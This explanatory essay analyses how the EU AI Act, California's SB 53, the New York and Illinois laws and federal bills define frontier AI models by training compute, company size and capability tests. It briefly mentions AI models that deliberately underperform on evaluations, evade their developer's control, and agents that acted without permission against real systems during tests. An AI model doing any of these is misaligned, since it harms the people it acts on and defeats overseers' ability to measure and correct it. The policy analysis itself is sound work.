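*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two steps the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that carry systemic risk. Article 3(63) first identifies general-purpose AI models, which learn from a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. (In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a network predicts the next word of a text.) Article 51 then classifies general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" as carrying systemic risk. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

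EU law treats compute only as evidence of capability. The Center for Data Innovation explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Officials can also designate a model.

In California's SB 53, compute is part of the definition itself. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, narrows the field in three stages:

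1. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, has a design meant for general output, and can adapt to a wide range of tasks.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
3. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under the law, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model even if its performance is disappointing, and the law gives its developer no way to contest this classification.

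New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq. It also had a clause for anyone who spent at least $5 million on distillation, a way of passing one model's abilities to another. Amendments in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that California's revenue test replaced the test based on computing costs. The model definition now matches California's too, with the same three features of a foundation model and the same 10²⁶ operations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

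Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds yearly independent audits but repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer almost word for word. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

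The revenue test applies to the company, not the model. Under AGORA's text, every frontier developer in California must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no customers could therefore train the same model as an established company and have far fewer obligations. California's legislators knew this and wrote into the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

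### The federal bills

A bipartisan group in Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but measures a company's size by its spending on AI as well as its revenue, both over three years.

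| | Which models | Which companies have the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ | Any size |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over three years |

The July bill also has a lower tier for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $3 billion would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws. One that earned nothing would be covered by neither, because the bill requires a company to meet both thresholds. That seems a mistake in a law about catastrophic risk, since a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

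*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In a scheme like this, the definition only has to select the right models for testing, because the test results then determine what happens to each one.

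### Working out which side a model falls on

A developer can estimate training compute C before training starts, from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D (words or fragments of words) in the training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from two steps. To predict a token, the network multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

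Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. This first training run takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than three times the EU's threshold but only 36% of the American one. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. The model generates 25 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them.

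| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing the attempts | 2 × 400 billion × 25 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Learning from the attempts | 6 × 400 billion × 25 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| **Total** | | **11.6 × 10²⁵** |

The American definitions count the operations used in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so this model crosses their line, at 1.16 × 10²⁶ operations. Without the operations used to write the attempts, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, just below the line. The statutes have no rule on whether to count those operations, but counting them seems the better reading, because the model has nothing to learn from until it has written the attempts.

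The formula is only an estimate. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number in use. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion for each token would give the same totals as the one above.

The hand-built and automated scorecards in the Fraunhofer experiment each use six facts and a constant, so the final regression has seven parameters, fitted to 105,000 borrowers. If each borrower counts as one token, one pass through the data takes about 4.4 million operations. Even with a thousand passes, a scorecard's training compute would be about two million billion times below the EU's threshold. The thermostat, the chess program and the medical expert system are not trained. Compute thresholds therefore avoid nearly all the borderline cases that make the AI Act's general definition of an AI system hard to apply.

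### Where compute and danger come apart

The 10²⁶ figure first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the figure and gives several reasons why compute is a poor guide to capability.

Distillation is probably the most serious. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model on the answers. Suppose the model above writes 2 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/28 of the EU threshold and 1/280 of the American one. Including the compute the teacher uses to write the answers brings the total to about 2 × 10²⁴, which is still below both. The student would therefore fall outside both thresholds even if it inherited most of the teacher's knowledge of viruses. New York's original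 clause on distillation might have covered it, but the March amendments removed that clause.

The center makes the same complaint about quantization (storing each parameter less precisely) and pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little). The complaint is weaker here, at least in America, because both methods modify an existing model. The statutes add the compute used for modifications to that of the original run, so a pruned frontier model still counts as a frontier model.

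But California's definition of a frontier developer leaves another gap. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose a small firm downloads a frontier model's parameters and cheaply retrains it to answer weapons questions it used to refuse. The result would count as a frontier model, but the firm would apparently not be a frontier developer, because somebody else did most of the computing.

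Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, someone could match the hypothetical model with 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, below the American line, and with 7 × 10²⁴ after four years, below the EU's as well. The real rate may be faster or slower, but any steady improvement would eventually bring the compute needed below both lines.

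Reasoning models cause a different problem because they do much of their computation when they answer. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token reply. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 4 × 10¹⁶, a hundred times as many. A billion replies with that much reasoning would take more compute than the model's first training run. None of this compute counts towards the thresholds, although the extra reasoning may be what allows the model to solve a dangerous problem.

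In all these ways, the thresholds can cover too few models. Over time they may also cover too many. According to the research group Epoch AI, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still referred to only a handful in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the number nearly doubling every year. The present number is uncertain because developers often keep the necessary figures secret.

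The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition that changes as the technology advances and covers only a small group of models. The EU's law already partly does this, since it judges capabilities against the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the threshold. But keeping the group small is a questionable aim, because a model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2030, even if two hundred others have surpassed it by then. Raising the threshold would remove such a model from the list without making it any safer, unless defences have improved.

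The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a stronger form of this fault. The regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and when raising it would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. But more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce equally capable models.

### Compute as a first filter

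Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections because they need only a quick way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not an exact measure of danger. Compute is especially useful for this because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. California's definition covers a person who has only "initiated the training" and intends to use enough compute, so duties can begin while the model is still in training.

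An official can also check the figure, up to a point. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the hypothetical model's first training run takes about 52 days. A developer who reported a tenth of the true compute would have to account for the other 47 days of chip use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call such thresholds comparatively observable and easy to administer, but crude. They warn that developers may arrange their training to stay below the line.

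California has written these practical advantages into its law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition based only on test scores would do badly on the first criterion.

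The American statutes also use compute only to choose the models. They describe the danger by what a model might do. In AGORA's text, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
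- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must set its own thresholds for the capabilities that could lead to such an incident, test its models against them and decide on safeguards. Two of the three dangers require an agent, so the agent-based view applies again at this second stage.

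Using the line only as a first filter makes it less of a problem if it covers too many models. If 200 models pass the line in 2030 and most turn out to be harmless, their developers will have done some unnecessary testing, and the revenue test spares small companies most of that. But this does little about dangerous models that fall below the line, because nobody looks more closely at a model the filter has missed. The EU's power to designate models deals with this better than a fixed line, provided officials learn of the distilled model in time.

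### Definitions by description

Most countries have no numerical line. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models by California's line. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere fall below that line on estimated compute. The researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 instruments that deal with general-purpose AI or risks specific to it. Of these, 42 define general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, and the other 59 (58%) don't. Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 have no such definition.

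The study could include an instrument that had no definition if the instrument dealt with a specific harm, such as AI-generated images or cloned voices. Brazil's electoral court, for example, has binding rules for people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Such a rule can work without defining the model that made the video, just as a law on automated decisions can work without defining AI. The missing definitions matter more where a rule is meant to bind a model's developer.

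Schwab and colleagues also collected 52 definitions and compared them on six features: scale, variety of tasks, training on unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potential for high impact. Training on unlabelled data was the most common feature, appearing in 22 definitions. Just over two-thirds of the definitions never mentioned the ability to perform varied tasks, although that is what makes a model general-purpose. Eighteen had none of the six features, because they defined generative AI by the text or pictures it produces.

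Only the EU's definitions covered all six features. But the researchers acknowledge that they drew the list partly from the EU's own law, so the EU was likely to score well.

In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, a developer has to decide whether its model fits a written description or a type of content. Only the EU and South Korea add what the study calls a capability trigger. But that category includes thresholds for compute and parameter counts, which measure what went into a model, so a regulator that wants to know what the model can do still has to test it.

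### Is the dangerous thing a model or a system?

Before anyone can test a model, they have to decide where it ends and the system around it begins. In their two reviews of academic papers and official documents, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models and related terms.

The new American laws blur the distinction between models and systems. SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, which is close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The July FRONTIER Act gives "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the same meaning. This matters little when officials are counting FLOP, because the count clearly refers to training the model's parameters. It matters more when they ask who is responsible for a harm, or whether a model has changed enough to need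 new checks.

Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added brought out the obscene output. The same model might have behaved properly in another application, so testing the model alone could have missed the problem.

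Suppose a developer gives an existing chatbot a memory, a web browser and the ability to run programs. Its training compute stays the same, but it can do much more, as OpenAI found when two settings tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model and leaves large developers to set out how they decide what is substantial. A developer could argue that adding a browser changes only the system, not the model. The U.S. House of Representatives text is clearer because it counts a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the parameters, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This rule is better because the danger depends on what the whole system can do.

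### Artificial general intelligence as a trigger

Some people would rather attach rules to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to a number of operations. The difficulty is that AGI has many definitions, and they lead to very different expectations. Sarma and colleagues list eight, among them these:

- systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people;
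- systems that match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task;
- systems that match a well-educated adult across the main cognitive abilities;
- systems that form and pursue complex goals by themselves;
- systems that can automate nearly all AI research.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Both forecasts are now old and look late. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the 69-year gap to the time it takes to put a technology to use, and some to the wording of the questions. In their own report, they describe high-level machine intelligence both as machines that outperform people at every task and as machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI in early 2026 was about 2033. Metaculus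 needs criteria that someone can check, and the ones it uses set a lower bar than many other definitions do.

The choice also affects when a government would act. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then people use it widely, and then it changes the economy. Job training can wait for signs of the third stage, but security measures have to come earlier, because a model that helps with cyberattacks is dangerous as soon as someone has access to it. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

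A dangerous capability may also arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined, so a law triggered by AGI could take effect too late. More specific triggers avoid this. The RAND report suggests reassessing plans when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when AI systems do more than half of AI research. Officials can check for either without agreeing on whether it counts as general intelligence.

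### How far capability tests revive the agent-based view

Defining a model by its performance across many tasks is very close to Legg and Hutter's idea. A general score usually has the form

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where each s is the result on one kind of task and each w is its weight. Υ has the same form, with environments in place of tasks and weights that depend on simplicity.

One recent proposal splits general intelligence into ten domains taken from psychology, including reasoning, memory and perception. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, as Sarma and colleagues report. Burden and colleagues (2025) propose a method, meant for use in law, that assesses whether a model is general-purpose by testing four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

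Unlike Υ, scores like these can be calculated. They also suit a regulator better because they measure abilities that people care about. But somebody has to choose the tests and how to weight them, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two models. Leading tests also often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years, and some leak into the training data.

A general score can also hide the dangerous abilities that a safety law is meant to address. Suppose model A scores 60% in each of ten equally weighted domains, while model B scores 40% in nine of them and 95% in the tenth, virology. A's average is 60% and B's is 45.5%, so a threshold of 50% would cover A and exempt B, even though B is the more worrying model for biological weapons. Υ has the same weakness, since it gives specialists like Deep Blue very low scores. For extreme risks, each dangerous ability needs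 its own test and threshold, as in the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted. These frameworks keep the agent-based principle of judging a system by what it can do, but don't combine the results into one score.

Such tests are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. A developer who hopes to escape a law wants its model to score low, and could test it without useful tools or give it too little time to reason. A model with goals of its own might also underperform deliberately. Neither the developer nor the model can reduce the number of operations that went into training, which is a good reason to keep counting them.

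Testing also comes late and carries risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Developers therefore have to choose precautions before the first test, when they have little evidence except the compute they used, what they observed during training and how earlier models behaved.
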